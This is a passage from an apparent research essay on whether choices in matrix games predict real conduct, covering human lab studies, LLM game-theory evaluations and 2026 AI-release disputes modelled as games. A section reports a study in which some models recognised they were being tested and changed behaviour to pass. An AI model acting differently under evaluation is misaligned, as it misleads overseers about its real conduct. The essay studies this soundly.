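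Role-playing kept several things that a matrix game leaves out, including the parties' roles, their conversations and their chance to make offers. Green did not remove these one at a time, so we cannot tell which ones helped. In most cases, Green also drew up the list of possible decisions after the conflict had ended. Someone forecasting a live dispute would have to list the options without knowing how it would end.

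Wagner, Jervis and Fearon question whether the games fit real conflicts. Wagner doubts that the usual games have the right structure, Jervis asks how anyone knows the parties' preferences, and Fearon argues that the games leave out the bargaining. Walt complains that too few scholars have checked their models against events, which would test both fit and predictions. Green's studies are about prediction, but they do not measure transfer, because no one in them played a matrix game and then faced the real conflict.

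## What experimental economists found about games and life outside the laboratory

Experimental economists have measured transfer directly by having the same people play a game and then face a real decision. Much of this work is about social preferences, such as caring about fairness or about what other people receive. Economists had taken generous play in laboratory games as evidence that these preferences also matter in markets and workplaces. Levitt and List (2007) questioned that inference in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal About the Real World?*.

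### Money and moral cost

In Levitt and List's model, a person chooses the action a with the highest value of

U(a, v, n, s) = M(a, v, n, s) + W(a, v).

W is the effect of the action on the person's wealth, which depends on the stakes, v. M is the action's moral cost or benefit. It also depends on v, since taking more from someone is usually worse, as well as on n, the strength of the social norm against the action, and s, how closely others are watching.

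Suppose a seller can save $5 by supplying poor goods. The moral cost of doing so is equivalent to $3 in the market, where nobody is watching, and $7 in the laboratory, where an experimenter is. The seller will supply good quality in the laboratory and poor quality in the market, without any change in character. If the saving rose to $50 and the moral cost under observation to $30, the seller would cheat even in front of the experimenter. Levitt and List expect money to matter more as the stakes rise, though they allow for exceptions.

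Moral costs can also explain why some people treat a Prisoner's Dilemma in money as a Stag Hunt. With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, a moral cost of 3 for exploiting a cooperative partner lowers T to 2, below R. If players feel that cost only when someone is watching, they face a Stag Hunt in the laboratory, where they are observed, but a Prisoner's Dilemma outside it when no one is watching.

### What changes outside the laboratory

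List tested how scrutiny affected sports-card dealers. In the laboratory, the dealers supplied better cards to buyers who offered more money, though the rules did not require it. List then sent buyers to a card show, where the dealers did not know they were in an experiment. When dealers thought a buyer could not get a card's quality checked, or was unlikely to deal with them again, they supplied little or no extra quality for a higher price.

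Levitt and List give evidence for several other differences between the laboratory and everyday life:

| Difference | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Anonymity | In a dictator game with $10, 46% of people gave at least $3. When the experimenter could not tell who had given what, only 16% did. |
| Context | Defection rates in a Prisoner's Dilemma vary widely depending on whether the experimenter calls it the "Community" or the "Wall Street" game. |
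| Stakes | When the sum in a dictator game rose from $10 to $100, the median offer fell from 40% of it to 20%. |
| Selection of participants | Card dealers who declined the laboratory experiment were less generous at the show than those who accepted, but the sample was too small for a statistically significant difference. |
| Available options | When people could avoid a dictator game, many did, and some even paid to do so. |
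| Length of the task | Workers who received a gift of extra pay worked harder for a few hours, and after that no harder than anyone else. |

Some of this evidence is contested. Levitt and List cite two studies that cast doubt on the anonymity result, and another that found no noticeable difference in behavior between stakes of $10 and $40. They also accept that laboratory games can understate cooperation, because strangers in separate cubicles have less reason to help each other than friends or relatives do.

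Most of these experiments show a change in average behaviour, but a game can still be useful for comparing people. In one study that Levitt and List describe, people who had never given to certain charities gave them 60% of their money in the laboratory. If the laboratory makes everyone more generous to a similar degree, the most generous players will still be the most generous people outside. To test this, researchers have to follow the same individuals from one setting to the other.

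### Forty correlations

Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2019), in *On the external validity of social preference games*, did this with several games and several real situations. An earlier version, Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2015), describes the procedure. The 363 participants, mostly current and former students in London, came to a laboratory on three days of the same week. On the first day, they reported how often they had done 20 kinds of helpful act. On the second, they played four types of game:

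- a dictator game;
- an ultimatum game, in which the second player can reject the first player's division of the money and leave both with nothing;
- a trust game, in which the experimenter triples whatever the first player sends and the second player decides how much to return;
- a public goods game with four players.

On the third day, the participants did an unrelated task and collected £30 in notes and coins. As they left one at a time, a research assistant approached each with one of five requests.

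| Request | People approached | Share who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Help carry two boxes to the basement | 50 | 88% |
| Lend a phone for a quick call | 44 | 70% |
| Give to a children's charity | 59 | 58% |
| Give to an environmental charity | 73 | 33% |
| Give to the laboratory's research fund | 48 | 50% |

The games involved eight decisions, so there were 40 correlations between a decision in a game and a response to a request. Only one was statistically significant. At the usual 5% threshold, 40 tests would produce two false positives on average if the decisions were unrelated to the responses. According to a summary by LSE, the university where the experiment took place, no correlation was significant after a correction for the number of tests.

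Participants who were generous in one game tended to be generous in others. Two thirds of the correlations between different game decisions were significant, which is some evidence of convergent validity. This consistency did not extend to their responses to the assistant's requests, and it barely extended to their own accounts of their past behavior. Only three of the eight game decisions correlated significantly with those accounts, and none of the correlations exceeded 0.2.

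The study was too small to detect weak relationships, so a game could have had some predictive value that went undetected. With 44 to 73 people per request, a correlation had to be at least 0.23 to 0.30 to be statistically significant, and higher still for decisions that only half the participants made.

Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez also combined the results of earlier research. Wang and Navarro-Martinez (2023), in *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field*, report that 39.7% of the correlations between games and outside behaviour were significant and that the average correlation was 0.14. The true average may be lower, because researchers are more likely to submit positive results and journals are more likely to publish them.

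A correlation of 0.14 is of little use for predicting what a particular person will do. Its square is about 0.02, so differences in how people play the game account for about 2% of the variation in their behaviour outside it. If both measures follow a bell curve, 54.5% of the people in the more generous half of players will also be in the more generous half outside the game, compared with 50% by chance.

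Even a high correlation would not show that people behave the same way in both settings. If everyone gave exactly half as much outside the laboratory as in the game, the correlation would be 1, but a tester who expected the same amounts outside would overestimate every gift.

### Camerer's reply

In a 2011 reply to Levitt and List, the economist Colin Camerer argued that they were judging many experiments by a purpose those experiments were never meant to serve. *The External Validity of Laboratory Experiments* (Kessler and Vesterlund, 2015) describes his argument that someone choosing a policy needs to know what will happen in a particular place, while a scientist may instead want to understand general principles. For the scientist's purpose, Camerer considered whether the laboratory resembles the field to be "both irrelevant and often unknowable and distracting".

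Camerer also argued that there was no evidence that experiments designed to mirror a particular setting fail to predict behaviour there. Estimates of two common measures, loss aversion and the preference for immediate rewards, differed about as much between laboratory studies as between laboratory and field. A difference between behaviour in a game and in a real situation is therefore not necessarily caused by the laboratory setting.

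Some individual studies have found agreement between games and life outside the laboratory. Baran, Sapienza and Zingales, in *Can We Infer Social Preferences from the Lab*, found that how people returned favours in a trust game predicted how they returned them in a real situation. But this study compares one game with one situation, and Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez warn that a literature made up of such comparisons may contain many chance findings.

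Laboratory and field results agree more broadly when researchers compare the effects of a change instead of the behaviour of individuals. In *Assessing the Correspondence between Experimental Results Obtained in the Lab and Field*, Coppock and Green (2015) reanalysed social science experiments run in both settings. The effects had a rank correlation of 0.73, so changes with larger effects in the laboratory also tended to have larger effects in the field. Coppock and Green caution that selective reporting and the choice of which experiments to compare may have distorted this figure.

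A game can predict how a change in conditions affects cooperation even if the average correlation between individuals' behavior in games and outside the laboratory is 0.14. Suppose that letting people talk raises cooperation by 20 percentage points both in a game and at work. The game has then predicted the effect exactly, even if the people who cooperate in the game are not the ones who cooperate at work.

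Kessler and Vesterlund think most experiments need to get only the direction of an effect right, not its size. The laboratory can then differ much more from the world outside it, as long as none of the differences reverses the effect. Levitt and List had already accepted that laboratory findings probably carry over in this weaker sense.

But effects found in the laboratory sometimes reverse in the field. In an all-pay charity auction, every bidder pays, including the losers. Theory and laboratory experiments indicated that such auctions would raise more money than other methods, but they assumed that everyone would take part. In field studies the auctions raised less because many potential donors stayed away. Laboratory experiments also found that sealed bids earned a seller more than a Dutch auction, in which the price falls until someone buys. A field study found the opposite. The price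 had dropped every second in the laboratory but only about 5% a day in the field. When other researchers made the price fall more slowly in the laboratory, the Dutch auction earned more there too.

Kessler and Vesterlund attribute both failures to a missing feature of the decision, not to laboratory methods themselves, and conclude that no laboratory method is known to reverse an effect. This explanation helps a researcher who can add the missing feature, but a charity that had already chosen its auction based on the first experiments would still have lost money.

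### Repeated measurements and closer games

One explanation for the low correlations between behavior in games and behavior outside the laboratory is that a single act is a poor measure of a person. Someone who is usually generous may refuse to give because they missed lunch or have a train to catch. Wang and Navarro-Martinez (2023), in *Increasing the external validity of social preference games by reducing measurement error*, therefore tracked people's helpful acts for 14 days and had them play three games on seven occasions. Behavior in the games correlated weakly with single acts, but the correlation rose substantially when the researchers combined many acts.

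A hypothetical example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose generosity in games and generosity in life have a true correlation of 0.5. Also suppose lasting differences between people account for 40% of the variation in one play of a game and 20% of the variation in one helpful act, and the rest is chance. The observed correlation would then be 0.5 × √(0.4 × 0.2), or about 0.14.

If lasting differences between people account for a share p of the variation in one measurement, they account for kp/(1 + (k − 1)p) of the variation in the average of k measurements. Averaging seven plays raises the share for plays from 40% to 82%, and averaging 14 acts raises the share for acts from 20% to 78%. The observed correlation then rises to 0.40, even though the people and the game haven't changed.

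The other approach is to make the game more like the situation. In *Bridging the gap*, Wang and Navarro-Martinez recruited 440 people, mainly students, and tried to predict their donations to a charity collector on a university square. They started with a standard dictator game and added features of the real encounter one at a time. A few weeks after the donation, they emailed the participants about volunteering and recorded how much interest each showed.

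| Game | Correlation with donations | Correlation with interest in volunteering |
|---|---|---|
| Standard dictator game | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| The recipient is a charity | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Players also earn the money first | 0.58 | −0.04 |
| A collector also asks for it in person | 0.65 | 0.03 |

The standard game explained 4% of the variation in donations, and the final one explained 43%. Most of the improvement came when players had to earn the money, though the order the researchers added features in may have affected how much each one appeared to contribute. Playing the games does not seem to have changed the later donations, since control groups that didn't play gave similar amounts.

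The final game is a good predictor partly because it is almost the same act as the real donation. In both, a woman with a bucket approaches someone who has just been paid and asks for a donation to a well-known charity. None of the changes to the game helped to predict interest in volunteering, and the correlation between the two real behaviours was only 0.02. A tester who builds a game around one situation should not expect it to reveal a general disposition to help. Wang and Navarro-Martinez still think games without context are useful for testing abstract theories or, with repeated measurements, for estimating a general tendency.

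### Two disciplines, two objections

Experimental economists know the money payoffs in their games because they pay them. They mostly take the game as given and ask whether people who play it one way will act the same way elsewhere, which is a question of transfer. International relations scholars start with a real conflict and have to work out the players, options and preferences themselves, so most of their objections concern how well the game fits the conflict. They can also rarely test transfer, because they can't have a cabinet play a matrix game and then create a crisis to see how it acts.

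The two objections overlap when people bring their own understanding to a game. Levitt and List report that the Orma, a people in Kenya, recognised a public goods game as a *harambee*, a local collection for projects such as a school, and gave generously. The experimenters had set the payoffs but not how the players understood the game. An international relations scholar might say the Orma were playing a different game from the one in the instructions.

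The charity auction failed for a similar reason, because the laboratory version left out the option to stay away. A tester who saw only that the prediction was wrong might have blamed the participants or the artificial setting. The auction experiments suggest instead restoring the missing features one at a time until the laboratory result matches the field. People who test AI models can do this, which international relations scholars can seldom do with a real dispute.

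### Which of the reasons apply to AI models

List (2026), in *Don’t Give Up on Lab Experiments*, defends the laboratory against economists who now prefer to work only in the field. The paper divides the difference between an effect measured in the laboratory and the same effect in everyday life into four parts:

laboratory effect − field effect = Δ_S + Δ_E + Δ_A + Δ_P.

Δ_S comes from studying the wrong population, Δ_E from the artificial environment, Δ_A from participants' awareness that they are being studied, and Δ_P from their choice to take part. This division was made for human subjects, but it also helps sort the objections to experiments on AI models.

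Selection changes the most. A model cannot decline a test, so Δ_P disappears. Economists usually study students in place of traders or ministers, whereas a tester can often examine the same model that a company plans to use. But a deployed system also includes instructions, tools and sometimes other models, so a tester who examines only the bare model may still have the wrong subject, and Δ_S can remain.

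Awareness of being tested still matters, because a model may have learned to respond differently to text that looks like a test, whether or not it has anything like a moral cost. A named game with a payoff table looks very much like a test. Testers have an advantage over economists, who generally need their participants' consent. Testers can disguise a test as ordinary work, although the model may still recognize it.

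The environment includes context, stakes and the available options, and all of these apply to models. Cobben and colleagues found that models cooperated far more when they read a story than when they saw only the payoffs. That difference was larger than the one List reports from changing a game's name, where cooperation halved when the game was called "Wall Street" instead of "Community". Stakes are a bigger problem for models than for people. A student in a dictator game can at least spend the money, but a model can't spend points in a prompt, so a tester cannot assume that raising them from 10 to 100 raises the stakes.

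The available options also affect choices, as dictator games with an option to take money showed for people. An AI agent at work can usually ask its user a question, delay or propose something else, but a matrix game allows none of these.

List also points out that people may treat a single game as part of a longer relationship, because most of their dealings in life are repeated. Professional bidders, by contrast, failed to carry their experience into the laboratory. They avoided overpaying in the auctions they knew but overpaid in an unfamiliar laboratory format. A language model could make either mistake, since it has learned from accounts of repeated dealings and from many textbook discussions of the Prisoner's Dilemma. If it defects, that might reflect the textbooks more than how the model would act as a purchasing agent.

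The correlation of 0.14 may not apply to models, because a correlation depends on how much the subjects differ from one another. If a group's scores in a game were five times as spread out, while the relationship with outside behaviour and the amount of chance variation stayed the same, a correlation of 0.14 would become 0.58. Models can differ enormously, with scores from 2% to 98% in the Prisoner's Dilemmas of Cobben and colleagues. Testers can also run a model thousands of times without it remembering earlier runs, which removes much of the measurement error that affects studies of people.

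The correlation may also be lower for models, because a person brings the same body, history and reputation to the laboratory and to everyday life, while a change of instructions can give a model a different role and different goals. If a model's behaviour depends mostly on those instructions, repeating the game will measure very precisely a behaviour that matters little in deployment.

The correlation is hard to estimate for models because there are so few to compare. With 15 models, an observed correlation of 0.5 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about zero to 0.8. The real uncertainty is greater because models from the same developer often share training data and methods, so they are not independent cases. A tester could learn more by studying one model in many pairs, each consisting of a game and a realistic task. The tester would change the payoffs in the same way in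 both and check whether the model's choices move in the same direction.

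## Whether an AI model's choices in matrix games predict its conduct elsewhere

Economists found a correlation of only about 0.14 between people's choices in games and their behaviour outside them. Researchers have mostly given AI models an easier test, checking whether a model makes the same choice when only the presentation changes and the incentives don't. A model that fails this test might still be predictable, but a tester would have to know which presentation most resembles the model's eventual work.

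### The same dilemma with and without a story

Cobben and colleagues presented their scenarios as a story, as a story with payoffs, and as a bare payoff table with actions called A and B. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the 14 models they tested on both stories and bare tables reached mutual defection in about 29% of the stories and 91% of the tables.

| Model | Both cooperate, stories | Both cooperate, bare tables |
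|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 79% | 29% |
| GPT-5.1 | 44% | 0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 0% |

The bare tables also hid differences between models. Only Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o showed any mutual cooperation on them. Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast gave opposite advice in most of the stories, but a company choosing between them could not have seen this difference from the tables.

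The effect of removing the story on cooperation varied by game and by model. The socially optimal outcome became more common by 2 percentage points in Chicken and by 18 in Coordination. In the Stag Hunt, its rate rose from 70% to 90% for Claude Opus 4.5 but fell from 84% to 22% for Llama 3.3 70B. A tester therefore cannot use a standard adjustment to convert a score on one version into a score on the other.

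Equilibrium play on a bare table also doesn't prove that a model understood the table. Llama 3.2 3B defected in every Prisoner's Dilemma table, which is perfect equilibrium play. But its score in No Conflict, where one action is best for everybody, fell from 100% with stories to 0% with tables. A model that always picked the same label could produce both table results.

Adding the payoffs to the stories had a smaller effect. Across the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, equilibrium play rose by 7.7 percentage points and socially optimal outcomes fell by 10.6. Socially optimal outcomes fell by 15 to 30 points for the GPT-5 models and a few others, hardly changed for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, and rose for Grok 4.1 Fast. The stories already ranked the outcomes, so the payoffs added only the size of the differences between them and perhaps a hint that the task was an exercise in game theory.

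### Distortion or missing considerations

A sceptic could say that the bare table is a cleaner test than the stories. The stories describe one action in responsible-sounding terms, and a model may choose it for that reason without weighing the incentives.

The opposite view is that real decisions have consequences that the table leaves out. In one of the Prisoner's Dilemmas, two psychiatrists recruit patients for a drug trial, and each can explain the risks fully or hurry patients into signing. The table lists payoffs only for the psychiatrists, but the patients bear much of the harm. A model that recommends full explanations may be trying to protect the patients rather than cooperate with the other psychiatrist. If so, the table does not fit the decision the model is making, because it omits people whose welfare affects the choice.

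The models' visible reasoning gives this view some support. Cobben and colleagues analysed 12,255 pieces of reasoning from four models. Appeals to total welfare were 21 percentage points more common when the players reached the socially optimal outcome, and appeals to the player's own payoff were 27 points less common. This is only an association, since a model might choose an action first and then justify it.

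A tester could separate concern for the other player from concern for outsiders by using a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperation harms outsiders. Price fixing is one example, because two firms that agree to keep prices high are cooperating at their customers' expense. If a model cooperates in the drug trial but refuses to help fix prices, it is probably responding to the effect on outsiders. If it cooperates in both cases, it may care about the other player, or it may be following whatever pattern the story suggests.

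A deployed agent would usually have a task, documents and instructions, so its situation is more like the story than the table. But work documents seldom rank the four possible outcomes by preference, as these stories do. Even if the story is the better test, its 47% rate of mutual cooperation is not an estimate of how often models would cooperate at work.

### Changes to the numbers and the names

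Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number changes neither the ranking of outcomes nor the equilibria. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) tested three older models in 1,800 ten-round Prisoner's Dilemmas, with penalties at a tenth of the original size, the original size or ten times that size. All three cooperated least when the penalties were smallest. Claude 3.5 Haiku's cooperation rate rose by about 25 percentage points with the larger penalties, while Mistral Large's barely moved. Cooperation also varied with the language of the prompt, and the size of the penalties made the most difference in French. A reported cooperation rate therefore depends partly on the payoff scale and language the tester chose.

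Models may also recognise a famous game and recall its solution. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (Nie, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3.5-9B answered perfectly on textbook games it could identify by name. On unnamed two-by-two tables in which one player's gain was the other's loss, it came close to an equilibrium in only 34% of cases, even with four attempts at each. The rate fell to 10% when the model was shown solved examples.

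The result shows that success on famous games is weak evidence of a general ability to work out strategic problems. It does not show that models defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma from memory, because many of these tables require a player to randomise with particular probabilities, which is much harder than spotting a dominant action. Training can also improve a model's ability to work out strategic problems. After practice on two-by-two and three-by-three tables, the same model's success rate on five-by-five tables rose from 2% to 61%.

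### Whether the model can follow the game

In a game with many rounds, a model can make a valid move without knowing who is winning. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, studied this with the AI development race that Fernández Domingos and Han had run with people, in which companies repeatedly choose between Safe development and faster Unsafe development that risks a setback. Pham and colleagues distinguish four levels of validity:

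- **Mechanical validity:** the software applies the rules correctly.
- **Task validity:** the model can recall the rules, work out the current state of the race, update it and calculate the result.
- **Representation robustness:** the model's choices stay the same when the wording or labels change but the game does not.
- **Comparison with people:** the model's sequences of choices resemble human ones, not just its average.

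In the test of the second level, Qwen2.5-7B, a small older model, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time and always found the right payoff for a single round. But it worked out the current state of the race in only 37% of cases, updated it correctly in 22%, and calculated expected payoffs correctly in 17%. A model that wrongly concludes it is behind may choose Unsafe because of that error rather than its attitude to safety, and the choice then changes every later round.

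Helping the model with the arithmetic may also change its behaviour. When Pham and colleagues gave it a card listing the immediate consequences of each action, it chose Unsafe 61% of the time, up from 52%. The margins of error overlap, so this is weak evidence of an effect. Only 3% of first-round choices changed, and most of the difference built up later in the races.

Pham and colleagues also retold the race in eight settings and replaced the words Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q. Six of the settings changed the model's play when P meant Safe, by as much as 34 percentage points compared with an abstract version, but none did when Q meant Safe. The assignment of letters was partly confounded with the order of the repetitions, so the letters may not explain the whole difference. The model also updated the race correctly in only 12.5% of cases in this experiment, so its choices are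 poor evidence of any policy on safety.

The paper then reports the choices of seven newer models, including Claude Opus 5, which did not take the same comprehension test. By the paper's own standard, those results show what the models chose but not whether they understood the race.

### What an average rate hides

In the first five rounds of the two-player race, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time and GPT-5.4-nano 54%. But when Pham and colleagues built statistical models to predict each next choice, the rival's last move accounted for 48% of the predictive weight for people and only 7% for GPT-5.4-nano. GPT-5.4-nano therefore probably responds differently from people when a rival chooses Unsafe, which a tester could not tell from the averages alone.

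Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk of a setback was 10%, and almost never when it was 90%. This matches the incentives, since joint safety is worthwhile at 90% but not at 10%. A simple rule based on the risk level would predict nearly all of its choices at those two levels, though its average Unsafe rate of 33% could be mistaken for moderate caution.

Pham and colleagues also ran races with three to five copies of two OpenAI models.

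| Model | Two companies | Three | Four | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 14% | 16% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 55% | 84% | 87% | 84% |

The table shows the share of Unsafe choices, averaged over the three levels of risk. The basic conflict is the same at every group size. With N companies and an average race of nine rounds, companies do better if they all play safe than if they all take risks when the maximum risk exceeds 9N/136. That threshold is 13% for two companies, 20% for three and 33% for five. The tested levels were 10%, 60% and 90%.

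The two-player race would have predicted GPT-5-nano's behavior among three companies well, but GPT-5.4-nano's poorly. However, the two-player figures come from a separate experiment, and a larger group also changes the round payoffs and lengthens the prompt. There were also only ten races for each combination of model, risk and group size, so the results cannot show that extra rivals made GPT-5.4-nano less safe.

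One sentence describing a company's executive affected the models' choices more than the number of companies did. Describing the executive as highly risk-seeking instead of highly risk-averse raised the rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people who played the same race, there was no such link between appetite for risk and choices. A score from a neutral prompt may therefore not predict well how a finished product behaves, because a product's instructions usually give the model a role.

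### Choices that no model made

A tester has to make sure that the model made a choice before interpreting it. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Mateo Pechon-Elkins and Jon Chun correct the first release of their study, which covered 1,855 games and seven models. They had limited each answer to 1,024 tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Some models used all their tokens on hidden reasoning and returned nothing, so the software substituted a default move.

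In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, an empty answer counted as defection by default. Empty answers made up 78% of the moves recorded for Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, but the first release described the result as well-timed strategic defection. In an auction, an empty answer counted as the equilibrium bid, so a model that had not answered appeared to play perfectly.

The first release also compared the models' play in a bluffing game with the wrong ideal rate. Each player draws a number from 1 to 6 and claims to have that number or a higher one, and the other player can challenge the claim. The researchers reported that the models' bluffing settled close to 34%, which they took to be the ideal rate. When they solved the game they had actually run, they found that players with low numbers bluff two thirds of the time in equilibrium. Much of the apparent movement towards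 34% came from default moves, which were never bluffs.

Another correction reversed a result about wording. The first release reported that models stopped bluffing when the game's description was more formal or shorter, but the zero bluffing rates came from an error in the analysis. In the raw records, Claude Haiku 4.5 bluffed on about 59% of low numbers under every wording, while GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from 8% with the original wording to 65% or more with the others. Only the original wording used the word "bluff", so that word, rather than the style of the description, may explain GPT-4o-mini's lower rate.

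The researchers also tested convergent validity by comparing each model's performance across different games. They first reported a correlation of −0.95 between skill at bluffing and skill at judging a partner's confidence. After they removed invalid answers, only four models had usable scores in both games, and the correlation was −0.36. Four models are too few for any such correlation to be statistically significant. Two rankings of four models can line up in 4! = 24 ways, and two of these are perfect correlations, one in the same order and one in reverse. Even a perfect correlation would have a p-value of 2/24, or 0.083, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

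### Groups that look human

A model can also reproduce a group's behaviour without behaving like the individuals in it. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, repeated a large human experiment in which each person played a Prisoner's Dilemma with several neighbours in a network. They tested nine open models and chose the version of Llama 4 whose average cooperation came closest to the human level.

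In both the human groups and the Llama 4 groups, cooperation fell quickly at first and then levelled off. On a regular grid, people cooperated 37% of the time on average, and copies of Llama 4 cooperated 29% of the time. But cooperation rates varied much more among people, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points, compared with 7 among the copies of Llama 4. Qwen3 32B, the model with the second-closest match to the human results, also varied less than people did.

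The model also followed different rules from human players. Among grid players who had just defected, having a larger share of neighbours who had just cooperated shifted the next choice in opposite directions for the model and for humans. Making a fifth of the players choose at random brought some results closer to the human ones but did not fix the mismatch in the rules.

A simulation like this might forecast average cooperation in a network similar to the original. Using it to predict the effect of a change, such as surrounding a defector with cooperators, would be risky because that effect depends on the rule each player follows. The agreement on averages is also weaker evidence than it seems, since the researchers chose the best match from nine models that behaved very differently.

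### Recognising a test

A model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Cobben and colleagues had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, read 2,666 pieces of reasoning from ten models and flag cases in which a model recognised a test and changed its behaviour to pass. It flagged nine (0.34%), seven of them from the Prisoner's Dilemma. No model's rate exceeded 2%.

This is stronger evidence that the models rarely wrote about being tested than that they rarely noticed it, because a model can respond to being tested without mentioning it. If models mentioned it in only one of every twenty cases where it affected their choice, the true rate of such cases would be about 7%. For five of the ten models, the judge also saw only a summary of the reasoning, which could easily omit a passing remark.

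A model may also treat a scenario as a textbook exercise without calling it a test. In one story, two hospitals have to choose the same technical standard. Claude Sonnet 4.5 began its reasoning by calling this a "classic coordination game" and picked the option listed first, on the grounds that the other hospital would reason the same way. A hospital's head of technology would more likely phone the other hospital to agree on a standard.

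Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues called the actions green and brown so that the models would be less likely to recognise the Prisoner's Dilemma. This may help, but the payoffs were still in the prompt, and a model that knows the game could recognise it from those.

### No direct test of transfer

Researchers often assume that matrix games represent real situations. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026), for example, treats them as examples of real social and strategic situations that can be studied under controlled conditions. A limited search found no study that tested this assumption by running the same models in a matrix game and in a realistic version of the same conflict, so there is no known figure for AI models comparable to the correlation of 0.14 in people.

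The scores from GT-HarmBench allow a rougher comparison between stories and bare tables. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a correlation would mean little because 12 of the 14 models scored zero on the tables. In the Stag Hunt, the correlation between a model's two scores is about 0.19, but with so few models the true value could be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.65. In Chicken, the correlation is about 0.68, but it falls to about 0.2 without Llama 3.2 3B and the two Qwen3 models. These correlations measure how well two versions of one test agree, and a model's conduct at work could be closer to either version or unlike both.

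Separate studies have also tested Llama 3.3 70B on different forms of the Prisoner's Dilemma. On the bare single-round tables, two copies of the model both cooperated in only 8% of games and both defected in 50%. In *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2026), two copies played 16 rounds and cooperated in every one. A tester who had seen only the single-round results would have badly mispredicted the repeated game. Repetition gives players a reason to cooperate, but the second experiment also used different payoffs and called the actions "Cooperate" and "Defect", so it is unclear how much of the change came from repetition.

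## Two AI disputes of 2026 reduced to matrix games

A direct test of transfer would need a matrix game and a realistic version of the same conflict, so the first step would be to reduce a real dispute to a payoff table. Two American disputes of 2026 are documented well enough in public to try this. One was about who controls the release of new AI models, and the other was about how fast companies should develop them. No party to either dispute has published a ranking of the outcomes, so every ranking below is an interpretation.

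### The dispute over releasing models

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on the cybersecurity risks of frontier models, the most advanced AI models. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* explains that the order directed national security agencies to build a classified test of models' cyber capabilities. The agencies then had to design a framework through which developers could voluntarily ask whether an unreleased model qualified. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, notes that the order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting".

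Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of a model called Claude Mythos 5. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, Amazon's report of a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, apparently triggered the measure. The article adds that there was no agreed threshold for what makes a model too dangerous to release. Anthropic withdrew its two most advanced models and restored them on 1 July (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026).

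On 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that it would first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) attributes this restriction to pressure from the administration. The voluntary framework was then still unfinished. The administration reportedly completed it in August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

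To turn these events into a two-by-two game, an analyst has to simplify them in five ways.

| Step | What stays | What drops out |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | The government and one developer | Amazon, other developers, customers, the courts, Congress and Chinese rivals |
| Options | Open or limited release; leave the developer alone or restrict it | Review before release, bans on some users only, temporary withdrawal |
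| Order of moves | Both choose at once | Commerce acted after the release, and OpenAI chose two weeks after that |
| Payoffs | Four ranks for each side | Doubts about the government's motives and legal powers |
| Communication | None | Classified tests and private requests |

### Whether the two sides face the same dilemma

Cobben and colleagues defend symmetric games with the example of a regulator and a firm. In this dispute, the developer could cooperate by limiting its release, and the government could cooperate by not restricting the developer. For this to be a Prisoner's Dilemma, the government's favorite outcome would have to be restricting a developer that had already limited its release. The developer would also have to prefer an open release to a limited one when it expected a restriction.

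Neither preference seems likely. A restriction probably does more damage after an open release, because more customers already depend on the model. A government that cares about security but has promised not to license models would presumably be happiest if the developer limited the release by choice. With the developer's payoff first, those assumptions give this table:

| | Government leaves it alone | Government restricts it |
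|---|---|---|
| **Limited release** | 3, 4 | 2, 2 |
| **Open release** | 4, 1 | 1, 3 |

The developer prefers an open release if the government will leave it alone and a limited release if the government will restrict it. The government prefers to restrict an open release and leave a limited one alone. In every cell, one of them would gain by switching, so the only equilibrium is for both to choose at random. If we treat the ranks as numerical payoffs, each player takes each action half the time and has an expected payoff of 2.5.

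The result changes if the developer chooses first and knows that the government will see its choice and respond. The developer then gets 3 from a limited release and 1 from an open one, so it limits the release, and the government gets 4. Both do better than when they choose at the same time.

If the government instead has to commit to one action before the release, it does worse. Leaving the developer alone would lead to an open release and a payoff of 1 for the government, so the government would restrict the developer. The developer would respond with a limited release, and each would get 2. The government could avoid this outcome by publishing a rule in advance that restricted only models above a stated level of danger, but no such rule existed in June.

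A less charitable reading of the government's motives produces a different game. Transformer doubts that anyone can tell whether Commerce acted for safety or to crush a company it disliked. A government with the second motive might rank the outcomes in the opposite order to the developer, with an open release followed by a restriction as its best outcome and an undisturbed open release as its worst. Restriction would then be the government's dominant strategy, so the developer could not have prevented it by limiting the release. Because the two rankings are opposed, no agreement could help both sides. The return of the models after 19 days fits the security reading somewhat better. So does OpenAI's experience, though the government may just have had a better relationship with OpenAI.

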